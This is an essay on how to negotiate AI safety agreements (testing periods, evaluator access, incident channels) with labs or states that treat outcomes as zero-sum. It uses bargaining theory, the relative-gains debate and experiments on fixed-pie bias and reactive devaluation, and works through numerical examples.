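# Negotiating AI safety agreements with counterparties who treat the outcome as zero-sum

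## Who bargains over AI safety, and the basic terms of negotiation

In an AI safety agreement, two or more parties accept duties or limits meant to reduce harm from AI systems. The parties are companies that develop AI models, public bodies that regulate or buy them, and states that compete over the technology. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, take part in many of the negotiations. Some agreements have the force of law or contract, while others rest on a public promise.

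AI safety talks run into trouble when a party treats the outcome as zero-sum, counting every gain to the other side as an equal loss to itself. Some public arguments about AI take this view. By September 2026, US President Donald Trump had rejected calls to slow AI development, arguing that a slowdown would let China pull ahead, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). Negotiation manuals mostly teach people to look for gains that both sides can share, an approach called principled negotiation. It is unclear how much of this advice works against a counterparty who sees no such gains.

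The parties may agree to a testing period before release, access for outside evaluators, or limits on use. A bill being prepared in the US Senate would let the commerce secretary put new models through safety checks before companies launch them. Six companies that signed an accord with the White House in September 2026 later agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

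A pause stops or slows development itself. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes a statement in which more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to slow development deliberately, though not to pause it now. An incident channel is a direct line for one party to warn another that an AI system has done something dangerous. The United States and China agreed to set one up in September 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

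### Who can walk away and who can punish

Who can leave without a deal, and who can punish the other for leaving, matters from the start in any negotiation between two parties.

When two labs negotiate, either can walk away. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development and for external evaluators with "employee-like access". International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, promised the same access. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also began to plan a joint standards body. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected industry-wide coordination, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). His competitors had no obvious way to make him join. A lab can respond to a rival's refusal by dropping its own promise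 or releasing faster, but either response gives up some of the safety it wanted.

Labs may be penalized for agreeing. InfoCom reported that lawyers have warned that coordination among the big labs could count as a restriction of output under US competition law. Amodei has proposed an exemption for safety work. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, thinks the labs do not need one.

A regulator's bargaining strength depends on whether a law is already in place. Before that, companies can refuse and lobby. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) relays an account of a White House plan for a public-private AI regulator, which stalled after Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, publicly opposed it. Once a statute is in force, a lab can escape it only by leaving the market, and the regulator can fine the lab or block a release if the statute allows it. The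 White House accord gives the government much less power. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as part of a self-regulatory framework, so a signatory that misses a deadline risks embarrassment more than a legal penalty.

A government that buys AI models can switch to another supplier, and a lab can decline the contract. Their freedom to do so depends on how easily the government could replace the model and how much of the lab's revenue comes from the sale. But the government also writes rules, grants licences and awards other public contracts, so it can punish a supplier in ways that no private customer can. The lab can respond mainly by withholding a product that the government has come to depend on.

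No court can force a government to keep its agreements with other states. Each state can leave, and each can punish the other by means outside the agreement. Four days before Bessent described the understanding on military AI, the US Commerce Department took steps to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies can rent in overseas data centres, The Straits Times reported. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can accommodate, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Progress on the incident channel so far supports his view. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that in mid-November public statements still did not specify what counted as a reportable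 incident or what either government should do after a warning.

Some agreements mix these pairings. Six states and ten AI companies, among them OpenAI and Anthropic, backed a "Paris call for AI safety and security" that includes independent testing, early warnings and the shutdown of systems that go wrong. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, it is unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

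### Outside options and the zone of agreement

Bargaining here means any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, by DiGiovanni, takes this definition from the economist Thomas Schelling, who had people and states in mind, and applies it to future AI systems that might bargain with each other. In the model, each side makes a demand and reports what it will do if the talks fail. If the demands are compatible, the two sides divide the resource accordingly. If both sides lock in incompatible demands, each does what it said it would do without a deal.

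*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes miscoordination, in which AI agents fail to cooperate although they share a goal, from conflict, in which their goals differ. The distinction also applies to governments and companies. Neither Washington nor Beijing gains from mistaking a technical fault for an attack, so a channel for communicating about incidents mostly addresses miscoordination. When one lab wants a long test and another wants a short one, their goals differ, so they need to bargain.

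A party's outside option is what it gets if it reaches no agreement. Negotiation manuals call the best such option the BATNA, or "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", a term from *Getting to Yes* by Roger Fisher, William Ury and Bruce Patton. In *BATNAs in Negotiation*, Sebenius (2017) points out that the word "outside" can mislead, because many negotiators cannot in practice get away from each other, and what happens to one after a refusal depends on what the other does next. He suggests that a negotiator in that position consider the full consequences of saying no, including the possibility that the best course is to keep negotiating. The advice fits AI well because a lab that leaves talks with a competitor still faces it in the market, and the harm from having no agreement depends heavily on how fast the competitor then moves.

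A party's reservation value is the worst deal that it would still prefer to its outside option. *Reservation price*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, recommends finding it by listing the plausible alternatives to a deal, estimating what each is worth, and taking the best. Where the consequences of a refusal are uncertain, Sebenius recommends using their expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. He also rejects the common complaint of having "no BATNA", because some course of action always follows a refusal, even if it is a dreadful one.

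The zone of agreement is the set of deals that every party prefers to its outside option. If this zone is empty, skilled negotiation will not produce an agreement unless a party's outside option changes or the parties find something else to add to the deal.

### One issue: the length of a test

Suppose two labs are discussing a period of joint testing before either releases its next model. Lab A needs at least 4 weeks, because a shorter test would find too little to justify giving a rival's staff access to its model. Lab B accepts at most 8 weeks, because beyond that it would do better to release its model without a deal. The zone of agreement runs from 4 to 8 weeks.

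Some invented sums of money show what the labs are dividing. Let each week of testing be worth $10 million to lab A in reduced risk, and let the joint scheme cost A $40 million to enter. Lab B gains $80 million from having a deal at all, say because customers trust a jointly tested model, and loses $10 million in sales for each week of delay. In millions of dollars, a test of *w* weeks then gives:

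- lab A: 10*w* − 40
- lab B: 80 − 10*w*

Without a deal each gets zero, so A breaks even at 4 weeks and B at 8. The two amounts always add up to 40. At 5 weeks A has 10 and B has 30; at 7 weeks A has 30 and B has 10. Every extra week moves $10 million from one lab to the other. (If a week were worth more to A than it cost B, the total would grow with the length of the test, but the labs would still pull in opposite directions.)

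This is distributive bargaining, or bargaining over how to divide a fixed amount. Harvard Business School Press' *Negotiation* equates it with a zero-sum game, which is right when the labs are choosing among test lengths inside the zone. The choice between a deal and no deal is not zero-sum, because any test longer than 4 weeks and shorter than 8 leaves both labs better off than they would be without a deal. Both therefore have an interest in signing, even if they fight over every week.

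The zone changes when a party's outside option changes. If lab B comes to expect that failed talks would bring an even chance of a government rule costing it $40 million, its outside option falls from zero to −$20 million, and it will now accept a test of up to 10 weeks. If a third lab instead offers B a looser scheme worth $50 million to it, B will accept no more than 3 weeks. A still needs 4, so the zone is empty. In both cases, the parties value testing as much as they did before. Having the power to punish another party means being able to lower its outside option, and a party with a good outside option can easily walk away.

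### Two issues: length and publication

Suppose the labs also negotiate over how much of the test results to publish. Lab A wants a long test and full publication, while Lab B wants a short test and a brief summary. Each lab divides 100 points between the two issues according to how much it cares about each. A puts 70 on length and 30 on publication. B can accept a delay but fears that full results would expose its methods, so it puts 30 on length and 70 on publication. A lab receives all the points it put on an issue if it gets everything it wants on that issue, and half the points if it gets half of what it wants.

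| Deal | Lab A | Lab B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split both issues evenly | 35 + 15 = 50 | 15 + 35 = 50 | 100 |
| A gets its way on length, B on publication | 70 + 0 = 70 | 0 + 70 = 70 | 140 |
| B gets its way on length, A on publication | 0 + 30 = 30 | 30 + 0 = 30 | 60 |

A long test with a short published summary gives each lab 20 points more than splitting every difference down the middle, though the even split looks fair. This is integrative bargaining, in which the parties enlarge the total by trading across issues they value differently. MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a house sale in which the seller may not care about taking the curtains, while the buyer may value them greatly.

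The gain exists only because A and B weight the issues differently. If *t* is the share of the length issue that goes A's way and *p* is the same share for the publication issue, A scores 70*t* + 30*p* and B scores 30(1 − *t*) + 70(1 − *p*). The total is 100 + 40*t* − 40*p*, which is largest when A wins on length (*t* = 1) and B wins on publication (*p* = 0).

Trading across issues can also produce an agreement when splitting them evenly would not. When there are several issues, a reservation value is a package of terms rather than a single number of weeks, as the Program on Negotiation observes. If each lab's outside option were worth 60 points, both would reject the even split at 50 points but accept the trade at 70. A negotiator who only offered to meet halfway would wrongly conclude that no agreement was possible.

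The parties still compete over shares of the larger total. Starting from 70 each, A could press for a fifth of the publication issue as well, in which case A would gain 6 points and B would lose 14. The Program on Negotiation's *distributive negotiation* therefore advises negotiators to enlarge the total and then claim as much of it as they can.

The two aims conflict because the labs must learn something about each other's weights to find the trade, but B can exploit what A reveals. If A admits that publication matters little to it, B may take that concession as settled and then insist on splitting the length of the test evenly, which leaves A with 35 points and B with 85. A lab that expects this has good reason not to reveal its weights, and then the labs may miss the trade.

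Lab B may also suspect that the offer of a trade is a trick. It would be mistaken with the weights above, but in other cases there may be nothing to trade. If B's weights were the same as A's, 70 on length and 30 on publication, the two labs' scores would add up to 100 under any agreement, so each point A gained would be a point B lost. The trade is also worthless to a lab that cares only about relative gains, meaning gains measured against the other side's, because 70 against 70 leaves it no further ahead than 50 against 50. Even a trade that both labs want can fail because of a commitment problem, where one of them will later have reason to break the agreement and cannot bind itself now. How should a party that wants a safety agreement negotiate when the other side denies, wrongly or rightly, that a trade could benefit both?

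## What it means for a counterparty to be zero-sum

People call a counterparty "zero-sum" in four different situations. Its payoffs may really be opposed to one's own in every outcome. It may want to finish ahead more than it wants to do well. It may mistakenly believe that no agreement could benefit both sides. Or it may see the shared gain and pretend otherwise to get a larger part of it. An approach that works in one situation can be useless in another. Evidence can correct a mistaken belief, for instance, but it won't move a rival who understands the deal and dislikes who gains more from it.

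### Strictly opposed payoffs

In game theory, a two-player game is zero-sum if the players' payoffs add up to zero whatever they do. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that if such a game has a finite number of strategies, each player can guarantee itself a certain average payoff, and the opponent can prevent it from getting more. Suppose an inspector can search one of two sites, and an evader hides a banned machine at one of them. If the inspector finds the machine, the inspector scores 1 and the evader −1; if not, the scores are reversed. Each does best to pick a site by tossing a coin, and on average both score zero. They have nothing to negotiate, and if either truthfully revealed its plans, it could only help the other at its own expense.

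Few real negotiations are zero-sum, although some scholars come close to saying that all of them are. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), which draws on the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner, argues that all gains from bargaining are relative, because the parties are dividing something and one can get a better share only if the other gets a worse one. The essay's example is the 1993 agreement in which China and India reaffirmed the status quo on their disputed border. India got less than it wanted, and any goodwill that followed did not change the division.

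The zero-sum view is right about the choice among possible deals, such as the length of the two labs' joint test. But both labs preferred a deal to none, so a deal could be a loss compared with what a party hoped for and still a gain compared with what it would get without one. If the payoffs are opposed even when compared with having no deal, persuasion is pointless, and a party can only rely on its own strength or bring in another issue on which their interests are less opposed.

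### Parties that care about the gap

A party may understand that a deal would benefit it and still refuse because its rival would benefit more. A simple formula describes such a party:

u = own gain − *k* × other's gain

Both gains are measured against having no deal, and *k* runs from 0 to 1. A party with *k* = 0 considers only its own gain, while a party with *k* = 1 counts each unit the other side gains as a full unit lost.

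Suppose a deal gives A a gain of *a* and B a gain of *b*, both positive, and each party values the deal at its own gain minus *k* times the other's, with the same *k* for both. A accepts if *a* − *kb* is above zero, so *a*/*b* must be greater than *k*. B accepts if *b* − *ka* is above zero, so *a*/*b* must be less than 1/*k*. The ratio of the gains therefore has to lie between *k* and 1/*k*. The larger gain must be less than twice the smaller at *k* = 0.5, and less than 1.25 times the smaller at *k* = 0.8.

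At *k* = 1, no agreement can leave both parties better off. Equal gains leave both where they started, and unequal gains leave whoever gains less worse off. The two utilities add up to (1 − *k*)(*a* + *b*), which is zero at *k* = 1, so any negotiation between two parties who care this much about the gap is a zero-sum game in von Neumann's sense.

Suppose A and B are rival states considering a safety agreement. It would save each of them 10 in expected losses from a catastrophe, but it would also shift 4 from B to A, perhaps because B has to delay a system that A has already finished. A therefore gains 14 and B gains 6. B values the agreement at its own gain minus *k* times A's gain. If *k* = 0, B accepts. If *k* = 0.5, the agreement is worth 6 − 7 = −1 to B, so B rejects it even though it would have made B safer. B rejects the agreement whenever *k* is above 6/14, or about 0.43.

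A can make the deal acceptable to B with a small transfer. If A gives B 1 of its 14, the gains become 13 and 7, and B at *k* = 0.5 values the result at 7 − 6.5 = 0.5. A transfer improves the deal for B both by raising B's gain and by lowering A's.

A counterparty with *k* = 1 can sometimes reach a deal if the other party has a lower *k*. If the parties have different weights, *k*<sub>A</sub> and *k*<sub>B</sub>, the ratio *a*/*b* must lie between *k*<sub>A</sub> and 1/*k*<sub>B</sub>, so a deal is possible whenever the product of the two weights is below 1. Suppose B has *k* = 1 and A cares only about its own gain. A could hand back 5, leaving itself with 9 and B with 11, and both would prefer this to no deal. But A must accept gaining less than B, which a lab might do for the sake of safety and a government in an arms race probably would not.

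### Whether a common disaster can move such a party

If a deal only saved each side 10 in catastrophe losses, a party that puts weight *k* on its rival's losses would value it at 10 − 10*k*. That is 5 at *k* = 0.5 and nothing at *k* = 1. A warning that both sides will suffer equally cannot move a party with *k* = 1, however bad the disaster, because it welcomes its rival's loss as much as it fears its own.

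But this treats survival as one more score to compare. A government may want both to outrank its rival and for its own country to survive. Suppose B counts the 10 in full as its own survival, ignores what A's survival is worth to A, and applies *k* only to the 4 that shifts from B to A. Its utility is then 10 − 4 − 4*k*, which is 2 at *k* = 1. B now signs the deal it previously refused at *k* = 0.5, and would refuse at *k* = 1 only if the shift were larger than 5.

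In the version without a separate value for survival, a party with *k* = 1 that expected to lose the race would prefer a catastrophe that wiped out both sides, since that would be a tie. Few governments seem likely to have this preference, so the result probably doesn't hold for the extreme harms most often cited in calls for AI safety agreements. It is more plausible for harms that both sides would survive, such as a damaging cyberattack, because there would still be a ranking to care about afterward.

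Warnings can also fail simply because the parties disagree about a fact, such as how much an agreement would reduce the risk. The saving of 10 might come from cutting the risk of a loss of 200 by 5 percentage points. If B thinks the cut is only 2 points, it puts the saving at 4, which leaves B no net gain after the shift to A, even at *k* = 0. Better evidence on the risk could then change B's answer.

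### When relative gains block cooperation between states

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, international relations scholars argued over how much relative gains matter. Realists such as Joseph Grieco held that states often pass up cooperation because they fear that others will gain more from it. Game Theory 101's *The Relative Gains Problem* gives a reason for this that doesn't involve envy. A state can spend the wealth it gains from trade on military technology instead of schools and parks, so a state may prefer no trade to a very lopsided deal.

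In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) accepted that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but argued that the effect depends on the situation they start from. It matters most in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. Suppose each side gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, while a lone cheat gets 5 and its victim 0. If each side subtracts half the other's payoff from its own (*k* = 0.5), the benefit of joint cooperation over joint cheating falls from 2 to 1, and the extra gain from cheating a cooperative partner rises from 2 to 3.5. By contrast, two states that only need to use the same format for emergency messages, and get 10 each if they match and nothing otherwise, still want to match at any *k* below 1.

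Snidal also found that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows. A rough calculation (not his model) shows why. Suppose B values a deal at its own gain minus *k* times the average gain of the other parties. When A is the only other party, B refuses the 14–6 deal at *k* = 0.5. If a third state joins and gains nothing, the average falls to 7, so B values the deal at 6 − 3.5 = 2.5 and accepts. At *k* = 1, B accepts once there are four states, if the fourth also gains nothing.

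A larger number of states may help safety agreements less than trade agreements, because outsiders also escape the catastrophe. If every other state also gains 10, B at *k* = 0.5 is indifferent when there are three states and accepts only when there are four or more. At *k* = 1 it refuses however many there are. The calculation also assumes that B compares itself with every state equally. If Beijing measures itself only against Washington, bringing in Canada and France does not change its decision. Snidal himself accepted that relative gains could shape cooperation where a few states are most central.

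In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist case instead of confronting it. Snidal answered with a further proof that his result about the number of states did not depend on the disputed assumptions. Grieco viewed Robert Powell's model more favorably but said it left out other sources of concern about relative gains.

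Powell himself argued that both camps should have asked what makes states care about the gap, rather than debating what to assume about their preferences. As *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* summarizes it, how much a state cares is an outcome to explain, and it depends on the security environment, including whether attack is easier than defence. Suppose B cares only about its own position but expects to lose *c* later for every unit by which A comes out ahead now. B's total is *b* − *c*(*a* − *b*), so it accepts or refuses the same deals as a party with *k* = *c*/(1 + *c*). If *c* is 1, B acts as if *k* were 0.5. B acts as if *k* were close to 1 only if it expects even a small lead to be decisive.

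This seems the most useful idea in the debate for negotiators. If a government's concern about its rival comes from what the rival could do with a lead, then limits on military use, or a slower path from a lead to a weapon, would lower *c* and widen the range of deals the government can accept. Telling it to care less about its rival will rarely work. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) finds a similar obstacle in AI research. A state that leads in AI may refuse joint safety work because the work could improve its rival's capabilities more than its own. The paper suggests that verification methods and shared protocols may carry less of this risk.

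### The belief that the total is fixed

During the Cold War, US Congressman Floyd Spence argued that the Russians would accept a treaty from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) only if it served their interests, and that if it did, "it cannot be in our best interest". This reasoning is valid if the two sides' payoffs are strictly opposed, but otherwise it leads a party to reject treaties that would benefit it. Psychologists call the belief that payoffs are strictly opposed the fixed-pie bias.

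*Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) reports two studies that compared negotiators' beliefs about the other side's interests with the actual interests. Most negotiators began by expecting the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Many learned otherwise as they talked, mostly in the first few minutes, and those who learned early earned more than those who learned late.

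The studies distinguished two errors that turned out to be unrelated. In the fixed-sum error, a negotiator assumes that the other side ranks the issues the same way it does. For example, a lab that cares most about the length of a test might assume its rival does too. In the incompatibility error, a negotiator misses an issue on which both sides want the same thing. Two labs might prefer the same outside evaluator, for instance, and each might offer a concession to get it. A substantial number of negotiators missed fully compatible interests and settled for worse terms than both could have had.

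Negotiators who start with a wrong belief can still succeed. *Judgment tasks and biases* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) analysed what people said aloud as they negotiated and concluded that success depended on whether they disproved their first assumption early. *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (Thompson and Hrebec, 1996) reviewed 32 experiments and found that agreements failing to satisfy a shared interest were pervasive, so the failure is not limited to one laboratory task.

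More parties may help here too. *Multiparty Negotiations and the Fixed Pie Perception* (Montgomery, 2020) describes experiments in which groups of several negotiators did as well as pairs at finding good agreements. The researchers thought that negotiating with several parties leads people to drop the assumption of a fixed total and use more cooperative strategies. In Snidal's argument, by contrast, extra parties help even though everyone understands the payoffs.

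Most of this research is about people in negotiation exercises, who have little reason to hate each other and can learn the truth in minutes. A government delegation has instructions from home and years of suspicion behind it, so it may not learn as quickly.

### Proposals from an enemy

People also judge a proposal by who made it. Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked pedestrians in the United States about a plan for drastic nuclear arms cuts by both superpowers, and varied only whom they credited with it. When they credited President Ronald Reagan, 90% thought the plan favoured the United States or was even-handed. The figure was 80% when they credited unnamed policy analysts and 44% when they credited the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) uses the term "reactive devaluation" for marking down an offer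 because an adversary made it.

Some of the drop may be sensible, because the Soviet leadership knew more about Soviet weapons than a pedestrian did and would presumably not propose the cuts that hurt it most. A second study is harder to explain this way. Stanford students rated possible plans for the university to sell its South African assets during apartheid, and they liked the eventual plan less after the university chose it than when it was hypothetical.

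*Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) reports the same effect in a much more bitter conflict. Israelis shown an actual Israeli proposal rated it lower if they believed it was Palestinian. In another of the studies, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when the researchers attributed it to the other side. Jewish "hawks", but not "doves", saw a proposal from a dovish Israeli government as bad for their own people and good for their adversaries. The researchers also examined whether people interpreted the terms differently depending on who they thought had written them.

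*Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements* (Malhotra and Ginges, 2010) complicates this picture. In 2006, interviewers telephoned 450 Israelis about the Geneva Accords, an unofficial plan for a two-state solution. They asked each person to imagine polls in which a majority of Israelis supported the plan, a majority opposed it, or no information was available, and did the same for Palestinians, which made nine combinations. If most Israelis backed the accords, 57% of respondents would vote for them, compared with 39% if most Israelis opposed them. Palestinian support made almost no difference on average, as 48% would vote yes if most Palestinians were in favour and 52% if most were opposed.

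The participants seemed to want balance, whereas people who believed in a fixed total should have liked the accords less when Palestinians liked them. When the two publics' reported views matched, 55% would vote yes, compared with 46% otherwise, and people thought a balanced deal was more likely to be carried out. The difference in votes narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the imaginary polls only weakly changed what participants believed about public opinion. *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction* describes another experiment with Israeli Jews, in which news that the opponents had accepted or rejected a concession changed how people rated it. So an opponent's approval can reduce support for a deal, but perhaps less when people worry about whether the deal will last.

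Leaders do not always react as the pedestrians did. When Gorbachev proposed abolishing nuclear weapons in January 1986, some US officials dismissed the plan as largely propaganda. Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, welcomed it, according to records published by the National Security Archive. According to first-hand accounts, the chief of the Soviet General Staff had military experts draft the plan in secret in the spring of 1985.

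Arguing for a plan's merits may achieve little if the other side thinks its enemy proposed it. The gap between 80% and 44% suggests having someone else write the text, and *Why Negotiations Fail* (Mnookin, 1993) proposes using neutral third parties to overcome reactive devaluation.

### Hard bargaining over a shared gain

Mnookin lists strategic behaviour and errors of judgement as separate barriers to agreement. A party may want a deal, know that the other side wants it too, and deny both. Lab B, which could accept a test of up to 8 weeks, might insist that testing only helps its rival and that 4 weeks and a day is already a sacrifice. If lab A believes this, B keeps almost all of the $40 million the two labs were dividing.

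Hard bargaining is normal even among parties who want to cooperate, because a shared interest in having a treaty gives neither side a reason to be generous about its terms. James Fearon points out in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that states can always write an arms, trade or environmental treaty in many ways, so they must bargain over which version to adopt before they face the problem of enforcing it.

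Cooperative language can hide zero-sum conduct. Recent historians of SALT have argued that Washington used the talks to limit Soviet advantages, including numerical ones, while leaving its own strengths in high technology unconstrained. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the Reagan and George H. W. Bush administrations continued this approach in the 1980s while describing their aims as strategic stability.

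Mnookin also names conflicts between negotiators and the people they represent. A minister may believe that an agreement is good for the country and still denounce it, because voters reward toughness. More proof that both sides would gain won't help with such a counterparty, because it already knows this. Offering it concessions to drop its objections rewards it for raising them. It is better to keep a good outside option and let the counterparty discover that it loses something by holding out.

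### Telling them apart

All four can produce the same refusal, so a negotiator has to tell them apart by how the other side responds when the offer changes. The table gives the expected responses, assuming the other side understands the terms of each test.

| Counterparty | A new term that helps both equally | Several packages worth the same to oneself | Giving up part of one's own gain |
|---|---|---|---|
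| Strictly opposed payoffs | No such term exists | Has no preference among them | Welcomes it, because it receives whatever the other side loses |
| Cares about relative gains, *k* below 1 | Accepts | Picks the one best for itself | May go from refusing to accepting |
| Wrongly believes the total is fixed | Suspects a trick, then accepts once it works out its own gain | Picks one, which shows that the interests differ | Has little reason to change its answer |
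| Bargains hard over a shared gain | Takes it and asks for more | Picks one, or pretends not to care | Keeps asking, because its own share has not grown |

If Lab A assigns 70 points to test length and 30 to publication, it can offer B two packages that are each worth 70 points to A. The first is a long test with only a brief summary published. The second is full publication with four-sevenths of what A wants on length, which gives A 30 + 40 points. If B has the opposite weights, it scores 70 from the first package and about 13 from the second, so it will choose the first. If B has the same weights as A, it scores 30 either way and has no reason to prefer one.

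This works even with a party whose *k* = 1. A's gain is the same in both packages, so B subtracts the same amount from each, and its choice depends only on what it wants for itself. That choice shows A what B's priorities are, without A having to rely on B to answer questions honestly. *Multi-issue offers strategy and joint gains in negotiations* (Yao, Brett and colleagues, 2021) studies offers that combine several issues as a route to joint gains for negotiators who do not trust each other. B may still refuse to sign the package it prefers.

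A party can best detect a counterparty's concern for relative gains by giving up part of its own gain. In the 14–6 deal, suppose A agreed not to use 4 of its 14, without passing any of it to B. At *k* = 0.5, B would now value the deal at 6 − 5 = 1 and accept, though its own gain is still 6. A hard bargainer would have no such reason to change its mind. The test requires A to give up some of its gain, and B must be able to see that A has done so.

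### What the public statements on the AI race reveal

Public rhetoric about AI is often zero-sum. The White House titled its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". At the Paris summit that February, Vice President JD Vance said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". A government might say these things because it cares about its rank, because it wrongly thinks safety always slows development, or because it is staking out a position before talks with Europe. Offering it a safety measure that slowed nobody down would help show which reason applies.

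Trump's argument that a slowdown would let China pull ahead is also weaker evidence of a high *k* than it looks. Even a party with *k* = 0 would reject a one-sided slowdown if falling behind hurt it. The argument would point to a high *k* only if he also refused an equal slowdown that both countries could verify.

Actions are better evidence of whether a government treats the outcome as zero-sum. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips at some cost to the American companies that sell them, and a government that gives up gains of its own to reduce a rival's is behaving as if *k* were above zero. The United States may care about rank for its own sake, or it may fear what China would do with the chips. Limits on military use would address only the fear. VOA reports that Chris McGuire thinks the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can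 catch up. If he is right, both governments have reason to think that small gains could matter a great deal.

Yet Washington and Beijing also agreed to an incident channel, which would help both. Two parties with *k* = 1 would see no value in it. Bucknall and colleagues describe a similar case from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonation. An American government that counted every Soviet gain as an equal loss would have had little reason to do so. The incident channel is weaker evidence so far, since agreeing to set one up commits the two governments to almost nothing. Still, it suggests that a government can treat chips as a contest and accidents as a shared problem, so it is a mistake to give a country a single *k* for every issue.

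China's public language has been more cooperative. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organization for AI cooperation. The history of SALT is a reason for caution about inferring a low *k* from such statements. A better indication would be whether China accepted limits where it is strong.

A party's *k* can also differ between rivals. In January 2025 Dario Amodei argued for strict chip controls to keep the United States ahead of China, and in September 2026 he asked his American competitors to slow down with him. Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic on access for evaluators after Anthropic had made its own promise. That looks like accepting an equal term, but OpenAI could also have done it just to stop a rival from looking more responsible, as a company with *k* = 1 would.

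Mark Zuckerberg's refusal to join industry-wide coordination does not show that he sees the matter as zero-sum, because a company that cares only about its own profit would also refuse to join a scheme that reduced it. His competitors could test whether he does by offering to accept stricter duties themselves while leaving Meta's terms unchanged. If Meta then joined, that would show it had refused because of what the others stood to gain.

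## Standard negotiation advice and where it fails

Roger Fisher and William Ury's *Getting to Yes* (1981) argues against positional bargaining, in which each side states a demand and gives ground slowly until they agree or one walks out. Fisher and Ury propose principled negotiation instead. *Cooperative or Interest-Based Negotiation* (Folberg, Golann and colleagues, 2010), a law school text, lists the method's five parts.

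Negotiators should separate the people from the problem, so that they don't choose terms out of anger at a rival. They should look past what a party demands (its position) to why it demands it (its interest). Egypt and Israel spent years redrawing lines across the Sinai, and each new line gave one side land at the other's expense. But Egypt mainly wanted sovereignty and Israel mainly wanted security, so a demilitarized zone under the Egyptian flag gave each what it valued most. Negotiators should also invent options that serve both sides. Where interests really conflict, as when a driver and an insurer argue over a wrecked car, they should settle the amount by an objective standard, such as the published price for that model. And they should know their outside option, so that they don't accept a worse deal or turn down a better one.

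Fisher and Ury thought their method worked even if the other side was unreasonable and didn't use it, because bullying gains nothing from a negotiator who yields to good reasons but never to pressure. They accepted that no method can win much from a party that holds all the power. In that case, they thought their method could still protect negotiators from signing a bad deal and help them make the most of what they have.

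Ury's later book *Getting Past No* (1991) is about negotiating with difficult opponents. He advises a negotiator to pause before reacting, acknowledge the other side's point of view, and answer demands with questions about the problem. The negotiator should then make it easy for the other side to agree without losing face, which Ury calls building a golden bridge. If the other side still refuses, the negotiator should use power to show it the consequences of not reaching an agreement, without trying to humiliate it.

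Robert Mnookin asks in *Bargaining with the Devil* (2010) when a party should refuse to negotiate. He argues that parties should negotiate by default, but can refuse after weighing both sides' interests and outside options, the chance that the other side would keep a deal, and the drawbacks of talks, such as the standing they give an enemy. He thinks Winston Churchill was right not to explore peace terms with Hitler in May 1940, and that Nelson Mandela was right to open talks with the apartheid government from prison.

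### What settles the division

None of this advice predicts how much each side gets. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash looked for a rule that would. He required that it leave no joint gain unclaimed and treat identical parties the same. The result also had to stay the same if a party measured its payoff in different units, or if someone removed deals the parties would not have chosen. He proved that the only rule meeting all these conditions is to choose the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over no agreement.

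Suppose A and B have 100 to divide. If both get nothing without a deal, Nash's rule gives each 50. Now suppose failing to reach a deal would leave A 20 worse off and B no worse off. If A receives *x*, it gains *x* + 20 compared with no deal, and B gains 100 − *x*. Nash's rule maximizes the product of these gains, (*x* + 20)(100 − *x*), which is largest at *x* = 40, so A gets 40 and B gets 60. In general, A gets 50 minus half the amount by which failure would hurt it more than it would hurt B.

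A safety-minded party is often in A's position, because it expects more harm from a failed negotiation than its counterparty does. If both expected to lose 20, they would split the 100 evenly again. A's public warnings can therefore raise or lower its share. If A convinces everyone that it would lose 40 but B remains unworried about itself, A's share falls to 30. If B also believes that it would lose 40, A gets 50.

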